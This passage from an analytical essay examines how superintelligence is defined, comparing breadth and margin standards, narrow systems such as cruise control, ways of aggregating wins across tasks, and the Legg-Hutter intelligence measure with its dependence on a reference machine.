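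Some weaknesses on the list are easier to repair than others. A machine that excels at intelligence amplification but is hopeless with people could use its research skills to give itself social skills. One that excels at strategy could arrange for human programmers to improve it. A machine that earned a lot of money but was poor at both AI research and planning would have a harder time improving itself. So a defender of the win-most standard can say that many exceptions would be temporary, provided that intelligence amplification isn't one of them, though they would still count as exceptions until the machine removed them.

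Bostrom allows that a superintelligence could be bad at some important things. He imagines an organisation with a huge number of well-coordinated knowledge workers, who together can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. But the organisation gets a few big questions entirely wrong, neglects the risk of destroying itself, and collapses after a short burst of growth. Bostrom says it would still count as a collective superintelligence if its collective intelligence was high enough.

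Bostrom's 1998 definition required a superintelligence to be much smarter than people in several fields, including "general wisdom". In his 2014 book, he describes wisdom as the ability to get the important things approximately right, and says that a system can be a superintelligence without it. The change is reasonable, because an unwise system can still be extremely powerful, and people may want a word for it. But it means that the exceptions allowed by "virtually all" could include a task as important as avoiding one's own destruction.

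### Two recent versions

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses two terms where other writers use one. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page of the supplement, defines one of them, "superhuman" AI, as AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true. Such an AI may be only mildly smarter than they are, and there may be "a few tasks where top humans still do better".

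This win-most standard isn't the page's definition of superintelligence, which requires an AI to vastly outstrip human intelligence, to the point that individuals and real-world groups of people are "completely unable to compete" with it in "any practically important domain". Such an AI could still lose at charades, but not at persuasion. The definition amounts to a never-lose standard with a very wide margin, limited to practically important tasks. Yudkowsky's earlier definition, in *Superintelligent* (2016), covered all cognitive domains, so the restriction to important ones is a concession.

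The two words are easy to confuse, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use them interchangeably in the book. They need the distinction mainly for a scenario in which an AI starts out only a little smarter than people and takes over the world. They argue that an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to cause human extinction, so their case depends little on where superintelligence begins.

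Anyone else who uses the definition has to decide which domains are practically important, and the answer can change over time. Factoring very large numbers was mostly a curiosity until the 1970s, when cryptographers built a widely used cipher that relies on its difficulty. If a machine had been worse than people at factoring, that weakness would have been harmless in 1960 but serious by 2000.

The Google DeepMind report's definition is closer to the one Bostrom gives on page 22. Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as a general AI with superhuman abilities across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". They exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They also require the system to outperform large groups of experts, which is a much stricter standard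 than Bostrom's.

Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" raises the question of whose interests count. The word "activity" makes that question matter less, because what people do is easier to establish than what interests them. But a task set based on activity also includes more trivial tasks, such as playing charades, so the exceptions allowed by "virtually" have to cover more of them.

The report's authors include Legg and Hutter, who each proved limits on what a single machine can do across all computable tasks. The report takes its general picture of intelligence from a measure they devised together, which averages a system's performance over all such tasks and gives more weight to the simpler ones. A system can lose at some tasks and still have a high average, so the measure suits a definition that allows exceptions better than one that doesn't.

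The report also considers a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. A system that lost to humans only at charades would probably qualify, because human help would hardly raise its overall score, but one that lost at persuasion might not. Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition. They argue that it could set a much higher bar and lead people to think, mistakenly, that humans would be obsolete, when humans would still be needed to get results that humans find worthwhile.

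### Margin against breadth

Most of these definitions require a superintelligence to win by a wide margin as well as often. A machine can meet one requirement without meeting the other. The table below compares four imaginary machines with the best humans in 100 broad fields and shows which wordings each machine satisfies.

| Machine | Much smarter in practically every field (Bostrom, 1998) | Greatly better in many very general domains (Bostrom, 2014) | "Superhuman" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) |
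|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better in 99 fields, slightly worse in one | no | no | yes |
| Far better in 60 fields, slightly worse in 40 | no | yes | probably not |
| Far better in 99 fields, hopeless in one | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal to the best specialist in all 100 fields | no | no | yes, compared with any one person |

The machine in the last row never beats a specialist at the specialist's own work, but it is better than any one person at nearly everything, because no human is an expert in 100 fields. Genewein and colleagues think that a system that only matches human experts, but does so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between human-level AI and their full definition.

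At the other extreme, a machine's whole advantage could lie in tasks that people can't do at all. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" as a system that can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do. Such a machine might win nothing if the task set contains only what people already do, but it could win some of the most valuable tasks if the set includes problems that people would like to solve but can't.

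A wide margin may also bring less power than one would expect. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but no animal came to dominate the planet as humans do. He suggests that a supercomputer might be more intelligent than us as an elephant is more intelligent than a mouse, without dominating us.

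Readers of the notes argued about a more concrete case, an AI that trades shares far better than anyone else and can do nothing else. One feared that the trillions of dollars it collected would give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that the world would sooner close the electronic markets and make people sign for their shares in person, on paper. If so, the machine would be stopped by a political decision it couldn't influence, despite being the best trader. But this would work only if governments noticed in time and acted together, and the machine's owners, who presumably do have political skills, might try to stop them.

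Few writers quantify how far a superintelligence must outperform humans. For a speed superintelligence, Bostrom takes "much faster" to mean several orders of magnitude, so at least a hundred times as fast as a human. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence would finish the same tasks in a tenth of the time or less. These minimums differ by a factor of ten, even though speed is the easiest advantage to measure. Neither Bostrom nor Genewein's group says how much better a poem or legal advice would have to be.

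### Whether the vagueness does any harm

A common reply is that the threshold can stay vague because superintelligence would be so far past it. Nobody needs an exact boundary between hills and mountains to classify Everest. Genewein and colleagues, for example, treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need to say precisely where superintelligence starts, as long as it is significantly above human-level AI. If Anyone Builds It makes a similar point about chess. There was no exact day when programs began to play at the human level, but they had clearly passed that level by the time they could crush the world champion.

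This argument is convincing about how large the margin over humans must be. If a machine designs in an afternoon what would take a thousand engineers a decade, it doesn't matter whether "greatly" means twice as good or ten times as good.

The argument is less convincing about breadth, because a machine can be far above the threshold at some tasks and far below it at others. Suppose a machine is vastly better than people at 85 tasks out of 100 and clearly worse at 15. Improving it further at the 85 would not settle whether 85% is "virtually all". Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may be jagged in this way and may progress unevenly, even though their theoretical measure of intelligence rises smoothly as ideal systems get more computing power. The vagueness of "virtually all" becomes harmless only once the tasks the machine still loses are very few or obviously trivial.

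Machines could take a long time to surpass humans in every important domain. By Arbital's rough dates, chess programs took about 15 years to go from trading wins with strong amateurs on a home computer to always beating humans, and chess is a single game with a single rating scale. General intelligence covers many domains, which machines will probably master at different times. Until a machine has mastered the last important one, people can reasonably disagree about whether it is superintelligent. A legislator who wants a law to apply before then will have to choose a percentage or write a list of tasks.

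## Whether a system that excels in one domain counts

If a definition of superintelligence tested only one task, a very simple machine could meet it. For example, if a law defined superintelligence as the ability to hold a set speed, cruise control would qualify. According to Caltech's *Cruise control*, it has been on sale since 1958, when it was an option on the Chrysler Imperial. Writers usually illustrate this problem with a calculator, a thermostat or a chess program. Cruise control is a useful addition because its whole method fits on one line, so nobody has to wonder whether it contains some hidden intelligence.

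### How cruise control works

The controller subtracts the car's measured speed from the speed the driver has set to get the error. It then sets the throttle according to the error, and repeats the process while it is switched on.

In the simplest version, the throttle opens in proportion to the gap between the set speed and the car's speed. HowStuffWorks' *How Cruise Control Systems Work* gives the example of a car set to 60 mph. At 50 mph the throttle opens quite far, and at 55 mph it opens half as far. Because the engine pushes less as the car approaches the set speed, the car may never reach that speed on a steep hill.

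The usual remedy is a second term that keeps growing for as long as the car is too slow. If *e* is the error, then

throttle = *k*ₚ × *e* + *k*ᵢ × (running total of *e* over time),

where a throttle of 0 is closed and 1 is fully open. The constants *k*ₚ and *k*ᵢ determine how strongly the controller reacts to the present error (the proportional term) and to past errors (the integral term).

In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulate a 1,600 kg car travelling in fourth gear at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *k*ₚ = 0.5 and *k*ᵢ = 0.1. On a flat road the car needs a throttle of 0.17, and the integral term supplies all of it because the error is zero. Then the road tilts upwards by 4°. Their equations, slightly simplified, give the following values.

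| Seconds since the hill began | Error (m/s) | Proportional term | Integral term | Throttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The proportional term provides most of the early response, and the integral term gradually takes over. After 20 seconds the car is back at its set speed, after dropping at most about 2.6 km/h below it. If the integral term had stayed at 0.17, the car would have stayed about 1 m/s too slow for as long as the hill lasted.

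The formula has no term for hills, and the controller has no map, camera or estimate of the car's weight. This hardly matters within its task, because the controller can correct for a disturbance without identifying it. Caltech shows a similar controller reaching a new set speed in about five seconds, even when the car's mass varies by a factor of three.

On a 6° hill, the formula gives a throttle setting above the maximum. A basic controller keeps adding to its running total while the throttle is fully open, and then overshoots the set speed. Engineers call this windup, and better controllers correct for it. On a 7° hill, this car can't hold 20 m/s in fourth gear even at full throttle, but it can in third, so a driver who changes down will outperform the controller at its own task.

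### How steadily people drive with and without it

Showing that cruise control holds a speed better than most drivers requires measuring drivers too. Vollrath, Briest and Oeltze (2010), in *Auswirkungen des Fahrens mit Tempomat und ACC auf das Fahrerverhalten*, found no earlier studies of how ordinary cruise control affects driving, so they ran one in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center. Each of 22 people drove three times over motorways and a rural road: once unaided, once with cruise control, and once with adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car in front. One person's data were faulty, which left 21 people in the analysis.

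The researchers compared how much speed varied in 13 situations. In four of them, three on the motorway and one on the open rural road, it varied less with cruise control than in unaided driving. It varied more in one, a bend with a limit of 80 km/h. In the other eight, the three ways of driving did not differ clearly overall.

This weakly supports the usual belief about open roads. The drivers were following a route, not competing to hold a constant speed, so some of their variation was presumably deliberate. The study also compared drivers alone with the same drivers using a controller, not with a controller alone, and the extra variation in the bend may well come from people stepping in to slow down. Its results also apply to ordinary drivers, not the best ones. A professional who opened the throttle to 0.69 just as the hill began would lose less speed than Murray and Åström's controller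 does.

With those reservations, the controller fares as follows under the three standards.

| Standard | What the controller would have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never-lose | match or beat people at every cognitive task | fails |
| Win-most | beat people at most or nearly all tasks | fails, with one win |
| Single-domain, where the domain is "hold this speed" | beat people at holding a speed | passes against most drivers |
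| Single-domain, where the domain is "drive safely in fog" | beat people at driving safely in fog | fails |

### Why the tasks have to be chosen first

The win-most standard becomes too easy to meet if it counts only the tasks that a system can attempt. The controller would score 100%, because it attempts one task and wins it. A paperweight would also score 100%, because it can hold down a sheet of paper all night and no person would manage that.

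The rule also penalises systems for being able to do more. Suppose an engineer gives the cruise controller a chess program that plays reasonably well but loses to strong players. The system can still do everything it did before, yet its task share has fallen from 100% to 50%. People would score very low under this rule, because they attempt thousands of tasks and are the best at hardly any.

The task set can't depend on the candidate. This isn't too difficult for the general standards, at least in principle, because someone can list human tasks before looking at any particular machine. It is harder for the single-domain standard, where the choice of domain decides the result.

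Driving in fog shows how much depends on that choice. In the simulator, unaided drivers slowed to an average of just under 60 km/h when they met fog on the rural road. Drivers using cruise control slowed to about the same speed, but only because they intervened. A controller set to 100 km/h and left alone would have kept the car at that speed through the fog. Because it holds its speed regardless of circumstances, the controller is good at the narrow task of keeping a set speed but dangerous at the wider task of driving.

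There is some evidence that the controller makes its driver slower to react as well. At two bends with lower speed limits, drivers with either kind of cruise control slowed down about seven seconds and four seconds later than unaided drivers. In fog the delay with ordinary cruise control was about five seconds, but this was not statistically significant. (The abstract of the journal version, *The Influence of Cruise Control and Adaptive Cruise Control on Driving Behaviour*, mentions delayed reactions in a fog bank without this qualification.)

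Holding a speed is a different task from choosing one. *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* describes 40 Boston-area drivers who borrowed cars for about four weeks. They were more likely to speed while using adaptive cruise control (95%) than while controlling the speed themselves (77%). Vollrath and colleagues found the opposite in a simulator, where both systems they tested reduced speeding. Whichever result is more typical, the driver chooses the speed and the system holds it, sensible or not.

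A defender of the controller can reply that widening the task is also a trick. Anyone can make a calculator lose by replacing "arithmetic" with "mathematics", or make a chess program lose by replacing "chess" with "games". This is a fair complaint, and it means that the single-domain standard needs some rule for what a domain is. One option is to accept only activities that people already treat as a whole, such as a profession or a sport with its own champions. Chess and translation would pass. Arithmetic would too, since offices once employed people to calculate all day. Holding a speed would not, because it has only ever been one part of driving. The rule is rough, but nobody has to look at the candidate to apply it. (How finely someone divides a domain into tasks matters too, because it changes how many wins the domain is worth.)

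### The case for counting narrow systems

The single-domain standard looks much more plausible when the example is an advanced translation system instead of cruise control. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of many separate services, such as translation, aircraft design and theorem proving, each of which could reach what he calls a superintelligent level. A translation system's job ends once it has turned one text into another, but to translate extremely well it might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. It could know more than any human about all of these subjects and use that knowledge only to translate. It would be strange to put this system in the same category as a cruise controller just because each performs one task.

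Drexler also argues that the standard definitions, Good's and Bostrom's, conflate two meanings of "intelligent". We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even if the child can't do much yet, but we call an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, we would still see intelligence in the scientist's work. In people the two abilities usually go together, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that performs the task without learning further.

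This helps the case for narrow systems. If competence is enough, a translation system isn't disqualified by being unable to learn chess. But the distinction also suggests a reason to exclude the cruise controller. Its running total records past errors, but the constants 0.5 and 0.1 never change, so it will handle its thousandth hill exactly as it handled its first. An engineer chose these constants, so any intelligence reflected in the controller's success is presumably the engineer's.

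Drexler warns against equating superintelligent-level services, even a complete set of them, with superintelligence as people usually picture it, a single agent with its own goals. In his account, general intelligence is the ability to keep developing new services, and a collection of systems can have this ability together. Each system could then be narrow while the collection beat people at nearly everything. Whether the collection would count under Bostrom's definition depends on how closely its parts worked together, since he excluded corporations partly for being too loosely integrated.

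According to Erler and Müller's *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom's 2014 book allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in particular cognitive domains but can't be applied outside them. Erler and Müller's examples are Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

Deep Blue is a doubtful example even by the single-domain standard, because its margin over the best human players was so small. It is also too narrow for the other standards. AlphaZero has the necessary margin, but it is less clear how many domains it has mastered. Its three games could count as three domains or as a small part of one, board games.

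Some domains are so broad that a system could hardly master them and remain narrow. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for an AI moral adviser better informed than any human expert. They say it would not have to be a general AI, but they expect that anyone who could build it could probably build equally good advisers on careers, money and happiness, since it isn't clear that these subjects require more complex reasoning. A moral adviser would have to understand people's motives, the likely effects of their actions and a good deal about how the world works. "One domain" can therefore mean anything from a line of algebra to most of what an educated person knows. The single-domain standard is most convincing for broad domains, where it is closest to the win-most standard.

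A more recent paper, Pesce's *Relative Superintelligence* (2026), distinguishes "relative" superintelligence, which is superhuman within a domain, from "actual" superintelligence, which is superhuman in all of them, and "projected" superintelligence, which impressed users only imagine a system has. Pesce thinks relative superintelligence is already here, and points to a model that found thousands of security flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades, and to another that scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. The two examples use different reference intellects, since Pesce ranks the first model above every living human security researcher but the second only above nearly all human mathematicians.

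Pesce uses the same noun in both cases for a practical reason. Borrowing from the programmer Steve Yegge, Pesce argues that each person can judge answers only up to a certain difficulty, and that beyond some level of ability no human can check a machine's work. In Yegge's words, "Superhuman means unverifiable." If this is right, narrow systems already cause one of the main difficulties people expect from a general superintelligence.

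Yegge's remark fits tasks in which judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, such as long-range strategy or the finer points of a translation, but it is wrong as a general rule. Cruise control holds a speed better than most drivers, and anyone can check it with a stopwatch and distance markers. A beginner who could never have found a winning move can still recognise checkmate. In Pesce's own example of security flaws, a tester can often confirm a flaw by exploiting it. Pesce also suggests that people could check a narrow system's work with a specialised system that would only have to be better in that one domain, an option that would not exist for an actual superintelligence.

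### The case for using a different word

AI Myths' *superintelligence is coming soon* calls calculators "a form of narrow superintelligence", but only to show that Bostrom must have meant something else. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, prefers to avoid the phrase, keeping Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and introducing the word "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds human performance "in only one or a few domains of interest". A pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold are both savants. In an illustration with 20 domains, Sotos draws a superintelligence that exceeds humans in 17 and a savant that exceeds them in two.

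Sotos objects to the term "narrow superintelligence" because it is wordy and because it corrupts the established definition of superintelligence. The second objection is the serious one. An adjective like "narrow" normally picks out some members of a group, so a narrow road is still a road. Calling a calculator a narrow superintelligence therefore implies that it is a superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would then cover calculators unless its drafters wrote "general" every time. Calling the calculator a "savant" instead avoids this problem.

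Although Sotos uses a separate word, "savant", for a narrow system, the paper's main argument is that savants working with malicious people are the more urgent danger, particularly in biotechnology. A superintelligence has to excel in virtually every domain, so it must include extremely capable biotechnology software, and Sotos expects that software to exist on its own first. Someone can accept this argument about danger and still refuse to call the software superintelligent.

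The pairing of a person with a savant also causes a problem for the version of the never-lose standard that treats dominance as sufficient. Sotos depicts the pair as dominant, performing at least as well as a human in every domain and better in two. But if dominance were sufficient, anyone who picked up a calculator would become a superintelligence relative to their earlier self. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this absurd result because it requires a very large advantage in every domain where one is possible. In practice, the pair may not even be dominant, because people sometimes perform worse with a tool than without it. Drivers in the simulator could have ignored their cruise control and slowed for the bends as early as before, but on average they slowed later.

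Yudkowsky also describes intelligence itself as efficient cross-domain optimization, which excludes savants more directly. Optimization means steering events towards outcomes that rank high by some measure. It is efficient when it uses little time, computing power or other resources, and cross-domain when the same system can do it in many kinds of situation, including ones nobody prepared it for.

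The cruise controller does well on the first two criteria. It keeps the car close to one speed, out of all the speeds it might drift to, using two multiplications and a running total. It fails the third completely. On this account, a narrow superintelligence is close to a contradiction, because a system confined to one domain lacks part of what makes something intelligent, however good it is in that domain. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo for a similar reason.

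Someone who prefers the single-domain standard can answer that breadth is a matter of degree, since AlphaZero learned three games and people aren't equally good at everything either. This is true, but it isn't a reason to count the cruise controller as superintelligent, because the controller would be at the bottom of any scale of breadth. The argument is much stronger for Drexler's translation system, which would act in only one domain but would have to understand what people write about in every domain.

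### Whether a cruise controller is an intellect at all

Bostrom's definition begins with "any intellect", so a critic might say that cruise control fails it because it isn't an intellect, however many tasks it wins. It is hard to test whether a machine is an intellect without relying on how clever it seems. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test for a related distinction. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or in terms of beliefs and goals. The test is which explanation better fits the system's behaviour.

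A "device", in their terms, is a system that one describes directly, by what it does in response to each input. An "agent" is one that one describes by the goal it pursues. Let *D* be the probability that the device descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and let *A* be the same for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts out thinking that the two types are equally likely, then

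probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It was still an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, so a system can be an agent without being very good at what it does. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall came out as a device. One could say that it wanted to avoid walls, but the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains it just as well. (The comparison was not quite even, because the only goals available to the agent descriptions were the four balloons. "Avoid walls" was never among them.)

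They also discuss the thermostat, which Dennett considered the simplest artefact that one can sensibly describe as having a goal. They treat it as a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. Cruise control looks like the same case, since one can either give the formula or say that it is trying to keep the car at 20 m/s.

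The car's behavior on the hill helps to decide between them. Ten seconds after the hill begins, the car is still slightly slow, though more than a quarter of the throttle is unused. A system choosing the best way to reach 20 m/s would presumably open the throttle further. The formula predicts the slow recovery exactly, so on this evidence the controller is more of a device than an agent.

Whether a system is better described as an agent or a device is a poor test of whether it is an intellect. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is purely reactive, yet Orseau and colleagues find it much easier to describe by its goal, winning at Go, than by its long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. It therefore counts as an agent, even though it is confined to one game. Drexler's translation system might be classed as a device, but he argues that an intelligent system need not resemble a mind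 or an agent. If he is right, anyone who requires an intellect to be an agent will exclude some of the most capable narrow systems.

Cruise control lacks the knowledge that a translation system has, and no goal explains its behaviour better than its formula does. The case for calling it an intellect is therefore weaker than for other narrow systems, so someone can exclude it without deciding whether a superhuman translator should count.

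## How wins over many tasks are added up

Suppose a system beats humans at nine tasks out of ten, and the one it loses is translation. Most people would accept nine out of ten as "most", and some would accept it as "nearly all". If someone then splits translation into ten tasks, one per language, and the system loses all of them, it wins only nine tasks out of 19. That is less than half, although the system itself has not changed.

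An admirer of the system can use the same trick. If one of its nine wins was chess, the admirer can divide chess into ten tasks, such as openings, endgames and blitz. The system then wins 18 tasks out of 19, or about 95%. So "wins most tasks" has no definite meaning until someone has decided how to count the tasks, or how much weight to give each one.

Choosing the tasks before looking at the candidate prevents this kind of cheating, but honest people could still disagree about which list is right, such as whether law is one task or forty. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) tests how much such choices matter by ranking 55 models on their average scores across different combinations of the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. The rankings vary widely from one combination to another.

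One remedy is to make similar tasks share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that tasks, unlike voters, have no right to equal treatment, and proposes weights meant to stop near-copies of a task from distorting the average. Ten translation tasks would then count for little more than one. But this method requires a measure of how similar any two tasks are, and people who disagree about whether translating Finnish and translating Welsh are different tasks will also disagree about that measure.

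### Circular majorities

Counting wins can produce a ranking that contradicts itself, even when everyone accepts the same list of tasks. Here are the scores of three systems on three tasks, where higher is better.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three systems, A, B and C, are compared on three tasks. A beats B at tasks 1 and 3, B beats C at tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A at tasks 2 and 3. If the better of two systems is the one that wins most tasks, then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied the same problem in elections.

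Requiring a system to win "nearly all" tasks doesn't get rid of these circles. With twenty systems and twenty tasks, each system can beat the next at 19 tasks, and the last can beat the first at 19. Suppose the systems finish task 1 in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and each later task moves the previous leader to the bottom. The order at task 2 is then 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 20, with system 1 last. System 1 beats system 2 at every task except task 2, system 2 beats system 3 at every task except task 3, and so on, until system 20 beats system 1 at every task except task 1.

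A stricter threshold makes the circles longer. On any single task, scores can't fall at every step around a circle and end up where they started, so at least one system must fail to beat the next. A circle in which every system beats the next at 95% of tasks therefore needs at least 20 members, and at 99% it needs at least 100. Comparisons between one machine and one human can't form a circle, but comparisons among many machines and groups of people could.

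Circles also occur among real AI models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a search for them in results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The contests were between measurements of performance on one subject, such as accuracy, speed and the length of the output, and a model beat another if it did better on most of three measurements. The search found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. (It tried every set of three measurements from a list of six, and one circle was enough for a subject to count, so circles may still be fairly rare within a subject.)

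A high threshold partly fixes this problem. If A beats B at 95% of tasks and B beats C at 95% of the same tasks, then A must beat C at 90% or more. The tasks where A fails to beat B and those where B fails to beat C together make up at most 10% of the total. At every other task, A is better than B and B is better than C, so A is better than C.

The guarantee weakens with each step, however. Suppose a company shows that its first model beats humans at 95% of tasks, then tests each new model only against the one before and finds that it wins at 95% of tasks. The second model is sure to beat humans at at least 90% of tasks, but the tenth is sure to beat them at only 50%. In practice the failures would probably overlap, so the tenth model would do better than 50%. Still, the company couldn't rely on the old tests the way it could if each model dominated the previous one.

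### Weighted averages

Giving each system a single number rules out circles, because numbers can always be put in order. The number is usually an average of the system's task scores, weighted by each task's importance. Splitting translation into ten tasks then gives it no extra influence, as long as its weight is divided among them.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. With equal weights, A, B and C in the table above all average 2. If task 1 has half the weight and the other two a quarter each, A leads with 2.25, followed by B with 2 and C with 1.75. Giving the extra weight to task 2 puts B first, and giving it to task 3 puts C first. Whenever two systems each do better than the other at something, weights can be chosen to favour either one.

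Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to choose weights that don't depend on any culture's interests, or even on those of humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far |
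| μ | an environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards |
| *E* | the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1 |
| *V*(π, μ) | the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ |
| *K*(μ) | the complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
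| 2^(−*K*(μ)) | the weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | "add up" |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |

Each environment serves as a task here, and its rewards define success. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simple ones more weight because they consider Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, part of intelligence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for guessing the simpler continuation.

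The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which isn't the same as its difficulty. A very complex environment would still be easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

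### How a high average allows losses

An agent can score very high on this measure and still lose to a much less intelligent one in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and the player gets the note by answering yes. Any intelligent player will be answering yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots a player who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer no and survive. The intelligent player loses badly in this environment, but earns more in the many others where the obvious pattern continues.

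The agent with the higher total can also lose in a huge number of environments. Suppose agent A earns 0.4 more than agent B in an environment with a complexity of three bits, whose weight is one eighth. This puts A ahead by 0.05. B could then beat A by the widest possible margin in a huge number of complicated environments without catching up, as long as their combined weight was less than 0.05. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, criticizes the measure because an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

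A high Legg-Hutter score implies that a system does well in most simple environments, not that it wins most tasks by count. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has only a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. According to Legg and Hutter, it would score below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one.

It is less clear where people would fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect humans to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. This is a problem for a definition of superintelligence, which needs a human score to compare with the machine's.

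Genewein and colleagues draw on this measure but don't apply it literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the maximum score. A less drastic option is to keep every task but give more weight to those of human interest.

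### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program that describes chess is very short, so chess gets a large weight.

Changing the machine alters these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. An environment's weight halves with each added bit, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million, even though such a constant is harmless for many other purposes.

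Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple. Hutter and Jan Leike later found that the problem was much worse than Legg and Hutter had expected.

Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this single environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine's version of the measure, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. The choice of machine can also raise the score of any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, as close to the top as one likes.

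These machines are obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but defining a natural machine is harder. A rigged machine needn't be bad at running ordinary programs. In a closely related construction, ordinary programs would have to be only about ten bits longer to run on the rigged machine. One could require short translations in both directions, but somebody would still have to choose the machine used for comparison. An earlier attempt by Markus Müller ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, but it failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

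One reply is that this flexibility is useful. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the measure's sensitivity may reflect the fact that there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can pick a machine on which chess environments are easiest to program. This is a good defence of the formula as a general template, but accepting it means giving up on a ranking that doesn't depend on anybody's interests.

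The same paper also proposes restricting the machine so that an agent's score changes sign if the agent swaps its responses to reward and punishment. An agent that scores 0.3 would then have a mirror image that scores −0.3. Doing nothing doesn't depend on reward, so the do-nothing agent is its own mirror image and has to score zero. This rules out machines that put the do-nothing agent near the top, but it still leaves many others. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also treats symmetry as a candidate requirement, and describes inherently desirable properties of this kind as elusive.

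*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer: if some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from data, that class can't allow arbitrary weights. This gives a requirement for a solution but not the solution itself. For now, whether one system is "more intelligent on average" than another depends on the weights somebody chose.

### No free lunch

If every possible problem counts equally, no system is better than any other. Equal counting is possible when the number of problems is finite, and it may seem fairer than choosing weights.

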